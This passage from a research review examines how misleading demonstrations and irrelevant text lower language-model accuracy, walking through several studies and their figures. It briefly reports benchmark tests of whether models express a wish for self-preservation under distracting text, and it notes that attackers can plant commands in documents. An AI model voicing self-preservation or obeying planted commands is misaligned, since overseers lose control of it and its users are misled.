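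The zero-shot scores are all consistent with a test set of 110 sentences, so one sentence is probably worth 0.9 points and the smallest differences mean little. The paper's text gives 96.4% and 98.2% as the clean scores of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its full results list those figures as zero-shot scores.

In the logic experiment, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or uncertain given a set of facts. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the eight demonstrations in each prompt, such as "Bob is a famous musician" in a problem about Alice, and shuffled the premises. They left the reasoning and the answer in each demonstration unchanged.

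Altered demonstrations did more harm on hard problems than on easy ones. On easy problems, none of the 12 models lost more than a point when all eight demonstrations were altered. On hard problems, Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6% and the 72B version from 75.2% to 71.5%. Both still scored well above their zero-shot results of 56.5% and 59.3%, so using altered demonstrations was better than using none. The same was true for every model on easy and medium problems.

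Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on hard problems, where it ended at 51.9%, about one percentage point below zero-shot. Gemma 4 31B also ended below its zero-shot score, mainly because even unaltered demonstrations lowered its accuracy, from 87.3% zero-shot to 85.9% with eight of them. Qwen 3.5 9B showed the same pattern, so ordinary, correct demonstrations can be worse than none.

For the maths experiment, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant quantities to some or all of the 16 demonstrations and left the worked solutions unchanged. They tested only Llama 2 models. On complex problems, the 7B model's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the demonstrations were altered, while the 13B and 70B models lost nothing. On simple problems, the 7B model lost 9 points, the 70B model lost 6, and the 13B model lost none. The paper gives no zero-shot scores for maths, so even the fall to 28.2% does not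 show that the altered demonstrations were worse than having no demonstrations.

### Neutral facts as a control

The drop in the sentiment experiment could have happened simply because the model had fewer good examples to learn from. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used their control, replacing the same number of reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". Each fact takes up a place in the prompt but gives no evidence about how to classify a review.

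| Model | 24 negated reviews | 24 neutral facts | 32 negated reviews | 32 neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.3 | 99.1 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.1 | 99.6 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 97.5 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 95.9 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 97.0 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 100.0 |

With 24 demonstrations replaced, both versions of the prompt still contained eight clean reviews. Llama 2 7B scored 99.1% when the replacements were neutral facts, but only 80.3% when they were negated reviews. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the content of the negated reviews rather than the shortage of clean ones.

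Someone repairing a prompt can leave in a demonstration that merely wastes space, because a few good ones can make up for it and it does little harm beyond lengthening the prompt. But adding a few good demonstrations may not be enough to offset one that misleads the model, so the user has to find and remove it.

The distinction is less clear when no good examples remain. With 32 neutral facts, Llama 2 7B scored 85.6%, 11 points below its zero-shot score, so useless text did some harm by itself. Qwen 2.5 3B did worse with 16 neutral facts (91.7%) than with 16 negated reviews (96.9%). The facts also look quite unlike the questions, which may make them easy to ignore. A sentence such as "The film runs for two hours" would have been a closer match.

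### A shift in the evidence

Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a model uses the whole set of demonstrations to infer what kind of input to expect, which features matter and how to decide. They write the prediction as an average over possible readings of the prompt, each weighted by how well it fits the demonstrations *D*:

P(answer | question, *D*) ≈ sum over readings *h* of P(answer | question, *h*) × P(*h* | *D*)

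A model might infer from the examples that it should judge the sentiment, or that reviews containing words of praise are negative. A negated review such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative, fits both rules. A plain favourable review fits only the first, so replacing favourable reviews with negated ones removes evidence against the false rule. If the model then applies the false rule to a plain favourable review, it answers "negative".

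If a model ignored the word "can't", a prompt full of negated reviews would be equivalent to one with reversed labels. Wei and colleagues found that large models follow reversed labels more readily than small ones, but here the negated reviews hardly affected most of the large models. This suggests that those models took the negation into account.

If the explanation is right, demonstrations should help more when they match the questions. Qiu and colleagues tested this with negated reviews as the questions.

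| Model, tested on negated reviews | Zero-shot | 32 plain reviews | 32 negated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

On negated reviews, the plain reviews that had been the clean demonstrations in the first test pushed 11 of the 15 models below zero-shot. Qwen 2.5 32B had answered every plain review correctly with 32 negated demonstrations, but it scored 37.3% on negated reviews with 32 plain ones, so its size had protected it only on plain reviews. Switching from plain to negated demonstrations improved 11 of the 15 models, as the explanation predicts.

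The two smallest models showed the opposite pattern. Qwen 3.5 2B scored 15.8% with demonstrations that matched the questions, far worse than guessing, and the explanation does not account for this. Matching demonstrations also lowered the scores of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which did best with no demonstrations.

Trouble understanding the unfamiliar negated sentences is unlikely to explain the results for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that lost the most in the first test. Both classified 93.6% of the negated reviews correctly without any demonstrations. It may still explain the results for Gemma 4 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, which were close to guessing.

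Neutral facts are even less like the questions than these demonstrations were, but they usually did less harm, so unfamiliarity in the sense of being unlike the questions doesn't seem to explain the harm. Qiu and colleagues also tried negated reviews with more heavily changed wording. When these made up a small share of the demonstrations, they did less harm than the near-copies. Both results suggest that a misleading example does the most harm when it closely resembles an ordinary one.

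The edits were small. The original and negated reviews averaged 0.92 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. A keyword search also picked mostly the same eight demonstrations before and after the edits. A retriever based on similarity would therefore be unlikely to screen out the misleading versions. These measurements show that the altered demonstrations were not arbitrary replacements, but they do not test what the model inferred from them.

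The position of the altered demonstrations also mattered, but not consistently. With 28 of the 32 altered, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when they were the last 28, nearest the question, and 72.9% when they were scattered at random. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that small models give recent examples more weight. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83.4% when 24 altered demonstrations came first and 97.1% when they came last. Some of these gaps may be noise, since with 24 altered at random, Llama 2 7B scored 88.2% in this test but 80.3% in the main experiment.

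Qiu and colleagues also compared the attention weights of two models, which control how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Only the first four demonstrations were clean. Both models attended strongly to the most recent demonstrations, but the larger model gave more attention to the four clean ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the attention a demonstration receives is not the same as its influence on the answer, a distinction Qiu and colleagues also make.

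Nobody has measured the influence shares *w* and *m* directly, so one can make the explanation fit almost any result by choosing suitable shares afterward. Qiu and colleagues describe the explanation as an abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism.

### Examples that fit more than one rule

A set of demonstrations can also fail to show which rule the user has in mind. *Debiasing In-Context Learning by Instructing LLMs How to Follow Demonstrations* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may be the main reason accuracy depends so much on the choice and order of examples. One demonstration can fit several mappings from inputs to labels, and a model may interpret it differently in different prompts.

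*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Each city is both its country's capital and its largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Adding examples that pair Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. A user who wanted capitals could pair Australia with Canberra instead.

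They tested this on two tasks. One was to name the sport associated with a country, and the other was to name the person associated with a company, such as its founder. For each task they wrote ten ambiguous pairs, which fit several rules, and ten identifying pairs, which point clearly to one rule. In the sports task, the identifying pairs used distinctive national or traditional sports. The test questions were the same for both sets. The table gives accuracy in percent for two Qwen3 models.

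| Task and model | 2 ambiguous | 2 identifying | 8 ambiguous | 8 identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 235B | 26.5 | 42.1 | 20.2 | 60.2 |
| Sports, 30B | 12.2 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 55.9 |
| People, 235B | 71.3 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 84.5 |
| People, 30B | 73.5 | 90.8 | 82.0 | 99.0 |

In the sports task, going from two to eight identifying examples raised accuracy considerably, while adding ambiguous ones made little difference. The larger model was no better at learning from ambiguous examples. The evidence is thin because each set had only ten pairs. The same three researchers had also already published these figures in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), so the two papers report one experiment. Neither paper gives zero-shot scores, so the ambiguous examples may have been harmful or merely unhelpful.

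A second test in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* uses arithmetic, where it is possible to calculate how much each example reveals. The numbers wrap round after 16, and the rule to identify is addition, with subtraction and multiplication as rivals. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it reveals nothing. Most other pairs give three different results. Tong and colleagues made 95% of the answers correct and spread the remaining 5% evenly over the 16 wrong numbers, at 0.3125% each. One correctly answered identifying example therefore multiplies the odds of addition against either rival by

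0.95 / 0.003125 = 304

while (0, 0) multiplies them by 1. When only a quarter of the examples were identifying, an ideal reasoner still gave the wrong rules an average probability of 50% after one example, 22% after four and about 1% after 16. Small networks of the type used in language models, trained on this task, learned from the examples more slowly. Their average error was 66% after one example and 29% after 16.

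In this calculation, an ambiguous example neither helps nor hurts. The explanation for the negated reviews is therefore incomplete. If a negated review fits the true rule and the false one equally well, it should leave the odds between them unchanged, and a model given a prompt full of such reviews should do no worse than zero-shot.

The scores may be lower because small models predict the labels of negated sentences with less confidence. Suppose a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90 under the true rule, because its reading of "I can't say" is slightly uncertain, and 0.99 under the false rule, which only requires spotting a word of praise. Each negated review then multiplies the odds of the false rule by 1.1, and 32 of them multiply the odds by about 21. The reviews would not change the odds for a larger model that gave the label the same probability under both rules. Qiu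 and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would fit the effect of model size in their sentiment experiment.

### Length as an accidental cue

Features irrelevant to the task can also mislead a model if they happen to correlate with one of the answers. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this with input length. They used seven datasets with two possible answers each, and gave the model the shortest inputs for one answer and the longest for the other, all with their original labels. They then sorted the test questions into six groups by length.

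The models did worse on questions that differed in length from the demonstrations with the same answer. For example, if the positive demonstrations were short and the negative ones long, the models were more likely to misclassify a long positive review. Each of those demonstrations might help with some questions and hurt with others, and an overall accuracy score could hide that difference.

The bias usually appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew as Schoch and Ji added more. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between the two classes was enough to produce it. They found that model size had no consistent effect between 350 million and 6.7 billion weights, and they tested no models larger than 8 billion.

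Picking the shortest and longest inputs is a worst case, and choosing demonstrations at random largely avoids the problem if length and label are unrelated in the data. Random demonstrations even counteracted a length bias that the researchers had deliberately introduced by fine-tuning, whereas demonstrations with the opposite bias replaced it with the opposite one. If complaints are longer than compliments in a company's files, random selection will preserve that pattern, and the user would have to balance the lengths. Other incidental details, such as a date in an example about someone's age, could mislead a model similarly.

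The length of the demonstrations may also affect the length of the model's answers. *GRAD* (2025) describes a system that writes short demonstrations for each question instead of retrieving existing ones. The answering model wrote more concisely with these than with retrieved demonstrations, and it reached its 256-token limit less often. An answer cut off before its conclusion may be scored as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. But the two sets of demonstrations differed in content as well as length, so the comparison does not show that length was the cause.

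## Irrelevant text around the question

Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy when it appears outside the demonstrations, such as in the question, in an accompanying document or earlier in the conversation. Because this text doesn't help answer the question, the natural baseline is the model's accuracy on the same question without it. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on how closely the text resembles useful information.

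### One sentence added to a maths problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, and the answer is 24 with or without it.

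The researchers produced 58,052 versions by varying the topic, names and numbers in the extra sentence, and tested a sample of 4,000. The table gives results in percent for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. The first three methods used a prompt with one clean demonstration.

| Method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
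| Worked steps (chain of thought) | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Splitting the problem into smaller ones | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Writing a program that computes the answer | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| Worked steps, no demonstration | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

The last column looks alarming, but the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem, and a single failure was enough to disqualify one.

Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they were on the same topic as the problem. With worked steps, accuracy was 63.1% with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% with an off-topic one, such as a sentence about a person's shoe size. Mentioning someone connected to a character in the problem also lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 68.3%.

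The model sometimes got a problem wrong without using the irrelevant number. One problem asks what Maria spends on soap in a year if a bar costs $8 and lasts two months. An irrelevant sentence says that a neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. When the model split the problem into smaller ones, it wrongly had Maria buying soap every ten months. When it worked step by step, it copied out the sentence about the neighbour and ignored the ten months, but counted twelve bars instead of six.

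Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their methods could solve. That put the clean scores close to 100%, whereas the worked-steps prompt solved about 60% of a broader set from the same source. Any change of wording may have undone some of the successes, so the 23-point drop may overstate the effect of the added text's irrelevance.

### Demonstrations that show what to ignore

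Shi and colleagues then added an irrelevant fact to the demonstration too. In the original demonstration, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The altered version adds that Liz has 4 peaches. Both versions have the same worked solution, which reaches 12 apples without mentioning the peaches.

On problems with an irrelevant sentence, the altered demonstration raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8% with worked steps, and from 54.4% to 62.2% when the model wrote programs. On ordinary problems from the broader set, its effect ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two, depending on the method.

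This demonstration contains a distractor but is not misleading, because it also shows how to handle it correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' noisy rationales, by contrast, the irrelevant facts appeared between the solution steps, so the prompt demonstrated including them in the reasoning.

A demonstration of this kind also has to suit the question. Qiu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant quantities to maths demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy, but their test questions contained no irrelevant quantities, while Shi and colleagues' questions did. Both results fit the idea that demonstrations help most when they resemble the questions, although the two experiments also used different models and numbers of demonstrations.

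Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information worked about as well as the altered demonstration, raising accuracy with worked steps to 77.8%. Combining the two gave 78.1%. Using four ordinary demonstrations instead of one was less successful. It raised accuracy on clean problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but when the prompt included the instruction, it lowered accuracy on the longer noisy problems from 76.0% to 70.6%.

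Taking the most frequent of 20 answers raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, though not on every attempt. Voting therefore helped far more here than it did against the inaccurate steps in Zhou and colleagues' work.

### Random and hard distractors compared

A random distractor is text chosen without regard to the question. A hard distractor resembles useful material for the question but does not contain the answer. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in NoisyBench, a benchmark the team released in January 2026.

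NoisyBench combines 11 existing datasets on reasoning, tool use, alignment (whether a model behaves as people want) and answering questions from retrieved documents. Each of its 2,766 questions comes in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chats between users and chatbots, and with a hard distractor.

The document datasets already contained hard distractors. For reasoning and alignment questions, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write text that looks relevant but doesn't help answer the question, such as a document about a concept mentioned in a science question. They then used a model to check that the text didn't change the right answer or give it away, and discarded 2.7% of the samples.

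They tested seven reasoning models, which write out a long line of working before they answer. The table gives each model's average score.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
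| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's average the most, but the effect varied greatly between datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on MultihopRAG with random documents (41.0) than with hard distractors (63.3).

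On most datasets, Lee and colleagues scored models by estimating the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, using eight attempts where the original benchmark didn't specify a number. A user who takes the first answer could therefore see lower accuracy than these scores. For tool use, they estimated the stricter chance that every attempt succeeds.

### How one score near zero produced an 80% drop

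*Lost in the Noise* reports a performance drop of up to 80% in its abstract. That figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in the same sentence as the 80% figure in the introduction, but its performance dropped by 38%.

The averages are harmonic means. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

harmonic mean = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + ... + 1/*x*ₙ)

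A very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply because its reciprocal is very large and dominates the sum. Scores of 98 and 2 have the same plain mean as scores of 50 and 50, but their harmonic mean is about 4 instead of 50.

Hard distractors lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on a set of customer-service tasks for a shop from 10.2 to 0.8. The harmonic mean is calculated from reciprocals, and the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is 72% of the 1.74 total for all 11 scores. With that dataset excluded, hard distractors lowered the harmonic mean from 41.5 to 20.3 (51%). They lowered the plain mean of all 11 scores from 48.5 to 26.8 (45%).

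The drop of 64% with random documents shrinks even more, to 25%, because it also depends on a customer-service score close to zero.

The table shows how the choice of mean affects each model's drop with hard distractors.

| Model | Relative drop, harmonic mean | Relative drop, plain mean | Points lost, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 29% | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 26% | 19 |
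| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34% | 25% | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 21% | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41% | 36% | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 45% | 22 |

A harmonic mean is reasonable for someone who wants a model with no serious weakness, but a drop in that mean does not equal the share of correct answers lost. The losses are still large with a plain mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without distractors, lost about as many points as the three smallest models.

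### Agents and alignment tests

In an agent, a model plans several steps and calls tools along the way. Lee and colleagues turned their reasoning models into agents by giving them tools such as a document search and a calculator. The agents scored higher than the plain models on clean questions but lower in all three noisy conditions.

Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on whatever a tool returns, that they carry false ideas from early steps into later ones, and that noise leads them to call the wrong tools and collect more irrelevant text. All three explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

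Lee and colleagues also report that random text alone can cause misalignment. As evidence, they cite results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's to 33.7. In their results table, however, those scores are for hard distractors, and random text lowered BBQ scores much less. The table below also includes a test of whether a model expresses a wish for self-preservation.

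| Model and test | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, social bias | 93.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, self-preservation | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, self-preservation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |

The self-preservation scores support the claim better, since random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 31 points. But the same chats lowered its score on the shop tasks by 35 points, and no one would call those failures misalignment. A wrong choice on a multiple-choice test may come from prejudice, an undesirable goal or confusion, and the score does not show which.

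### Why reasoning gets longer in one study and shorter in another

Lee and colleagues sorted distractors into five groups by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so prompt length alone does not explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models were checking whether the similar text was relevant.

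They conclude that more reasoning often makes performance worse when distractors are present. But this result is a correlation. A confusing distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, in which case stopping the model earlier would not help.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev found the opposite change in length in *Reasoning Shift* (April 2026). They placed a problem after a long passage of Shakespeare, after another problem the model had already solved in the same conversation, or alongside a second problem in the same message. The problems came from olympiad mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average number of reasoning tokens.

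| Model and condition | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with added text | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens, with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, science, after another problem | 89.6 | 88.7 | 12,927 | 3,334 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, science, after another problem | 85.1 | 83.8 | 12,364 | 4,722 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science, after Shakespeare | 78.3 | 57.6 | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad, after Shakespeare | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
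| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad, after Shakespeare | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad, after another problem | 74.8 | 72.8 | 29,615 | 30,421 |

Gemini 3 Flash, in the first row, had the largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, but its score fell by less than a point. Much of the missing reasoning must have been unnecessary for those questions. gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points with a smaller reduction. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each on two models, the losses were mainly on medium- and high-difficulty problems. Kimi K2 Thinking, in the last row, did not shorten its reasoning.

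Where the models mentioned the Shakespeare passage, they called it irrelevant to the problem and moved on. Their reasoning got shorter mostly because they did less checking. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the part before the first candidate answer became 12% shorter, and the part after it became 36% shorter.

To test whether the added text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model finished within those tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare in the prompt, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The word "wait", which often introduces a second check, became half as common. The reasoning up to that point was identical each time, so the added text must have caused the difference.

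The model also rated its own reasoning more highly when the irrelevant text was in the prompt. When rating reasoning it had originally written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, it gave the top confidence score 85% of the time with 16,000 tokens of the plays still there and 41% of the time without them.

Making the models check again recovered some of the lost accuracy, especially when the irrelevant text was removed. Gemma 4 31B scored 67.0% on the olympiad problems when they followed Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. A line telling it to check everything again raised this to 68.3% with the plays still there and to 71.8% once Rodionov and colleagues had removed them. It scored 72.7% on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, rising from 67.8% to 69.3% at best.

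Both studies' results can hold if the effect depends on the kind of irrelevant text. A hard distractor may give the model something to examine, so it writes more, whereas it dismisses a Shakespeare play but then checks its own work less. The studies' findings on confidence also differ with the kind of text. Lee and colleagues found that adding up to ten hard distractors spread the model's probability over more possible tokens, a sign of greater uncertainty. Neither study compares both kinds of text on the same model with the same measure of confidence, so this explanation is untested.

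### Stable averages that hide changed answers

Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even when its average score stays about the same. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. With irrelevant text in the prompt, 8 of those 70 answers become wrong and 7 of the other 30 become right. The score drops by one point, to 69%, but 15 of the 100 results have changed.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a paper from July 2026, use two measures to expose such changes. For question *i*, let

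change *i* = share of answers right with the text − share right without it

Instability is the average size of these changes, regardless of sign. In the invented case it is 15 / 100, or 15%. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of the questions with the largest losses. Here, eight of those ten questions went from right to wrong and two did not change, so the figure is 80%.

Real models can answer the same question differently on each run, so Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times with irrelevant text and 20 times without it. They also estimated how large the two measures would be from random variation alone, and subtracted that amount.

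The irrelevant text was 10,000 tokens of invented words, so it couldn't accidentally hint at the answers. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These models ran without extended reasoning, or with the least their settings allowed. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
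|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose by 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond.

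These results also suggest another reason for the size of the drop in the school maths experiment. A model that starts at 95% accuracy has few wrong answers to correct, so nearly every answer that changes goes from right to wrong.

The affected questions differed from one model to the next. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes in accuracy averaged 0.00, and their worst-affected tenths of questions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance, so nobody could identify the fragile questions by reading them. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

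Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, web pages, or a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same dataset. The conversation caused the most instability, probably because it looked most like the task. It also resembled a prompt full of demonstrations, so even ordinary exam questions with answers can change a model's response to an unrelated question.

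Models gave steadier answers when they did some reasoning. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 also improved sharply when its reasoning setting went from none to low, but going from medium to high did not reduce its worst losses further.

### Remarks that look like instructions

Irrelevant text can also contain a command. Someone who pastes in a document for translation may not notice a colleague's note to revise a paragraph, or a leftover line such as "Output as JSON". A model should translate these remarks as part of the document. Attackers can plant such commands deliberately, but *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies commands included without malicious intent, using a benchmark called DistractionIF, released in May 2026.

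Each test has one real instruction, such as to translate a text, polish it or extract information from it, and three stray remarks inside the text. A response passes only if it carries out the real instruction, ignores all three remarks and has the right format. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several models.

Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, run without extended reasoning, the smallest did best. The version with 0.6 billion weights passed 66.0% of the tests, the 8-billion version about 59%, and the 235-billion version 37.6%. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to treat a stray remark as relevant and act on it.

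As with reversed labels, a small model may score well because of a weakness, such as failing to recognise that a casual remark could be a command.

Su and colleagues also compared perplexities, dividing the perplexity of each distracted response written by the 235-billion-parameter model by that of a correct response to the same test. A higher ratio means that the distracted response is less likely under a model, relative to the correct one. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion one. But models of similar size from one family may also write similarly, which would lower the perplexity of the distracted responses for the larger models regardless of how the remarks affected them.

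Extended reasoning lowered the scores of ordinary Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, but raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of design and size are hard to separate, because the largest Qwen3 model is a mixture-of-experts model and the family has no ordinary model of the same size.

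The decline with size applies only to this family. The leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, but the remarks affected all of them to some degree.

### Distractors when the training data is known

When a model gives a wrong answer to a prompt that contains a distractor, the distractor may have caused the error, or the model may never have learned the answer. Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers usually cannot check whether it contained the answer.

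Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem in *NanoKnow* by using nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. They searched the 97 million documents in that text for the answers to two sets of questions, then had another model check that each matching passage answered the question rather than just containing the same words. They found answers to 66% of the questions in one set and 71% in the other.

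They then tested eight versions of nanochat, ranging from 561 million to 2.2 billion weights. Even on questions whose answers were in the training data, accuracy fell as they added more irrelevant documents, and it varied with the position of the document that contained the answer.

A model may not have learned an answer even if it appeared in the training data. With no documents, the largest versions correctly answered only about a quarter of those questions in the first set. Adding the passage that contained the answer roughly doubled that share. The result therefore shows that exposure during training does not protect a small model from distractors. It is harder to say whether firmly stored knowledge would. In all but the smallest models, though, accuracy without documents was more than twice as high for answers that appeared often in the training data as for rare ones.

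### Do stronger models outgrow the problem?

The strongest evidence for this claim comes from tests that add random text and report average scores. In 2023, adding one irrelevant sentence lowered code-davinci-002's score on school mathematics by 23 points. In tests published in July 2026, adding 10,000 tokens of invented words changed GPT-5.5's average by no more than 0.9 points on any of four datasets. The tests differ too much for a comparison to show how much models have improved, but a 23-point drop would have been obvious in the 2026 results.

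Newer models are not always more stable. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation was lower than GPT-5.4's on three of the four datasets but higher on SimpleQA, where it was 11.0 points compared with 7.4 for GPT-5.4. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 was less stable than the older GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues tracked Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and found that its sensitivity to irrelevant text grew during pretraining as its exam scores improved. Instruction fine-tuning then increased this sensitivity substantially, with little change in accuracy.

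The evidence on hard distractors is less encouraging. In NoisyBench, the four strongest models lost a smaller share of their plain average than the three weakest, which supports the claim. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score without distractors, lost more than the other three strong models, whichever mean one uses. The two largest losses in the table from *Reasoning Shift* also came from capable models of 2025 and 2026. The strongest evidence of improvement therefore comes from a different kind of text than the strongest evidence of continued harm. GPT-5.5 did well against invented words, which are obviously irrelevant, and NoisyBench did not test GPT-5.5.

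The newest models in all these tests date from about spring 2026, so the figures may not describe later ones.

A small remaining effect can still matter to an agent. Suppose irrelevant text turns a correct step into a wrong one 1% of the time, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Over 50 steps, the chance of failure from this cause is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which would lower the figure. On a benchmark of single questions, the same effect would cost one point at most, and answers that changed from wrong to right could hide even that.

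## What happens inside the model when it is distracted

Accuracy scores show how much noisy text harms a model's answers, but not why. Researchers look for the cause by examining the model's intermediate computations and switching off parts of the model to see what changes. They have found that some parts copy the labels of similar demonstrations, and that tokens become more probable simply because they have appeared in the prompt. It is less clear how many wrong answers these two mechanisms explain.

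### Layers and attention heads

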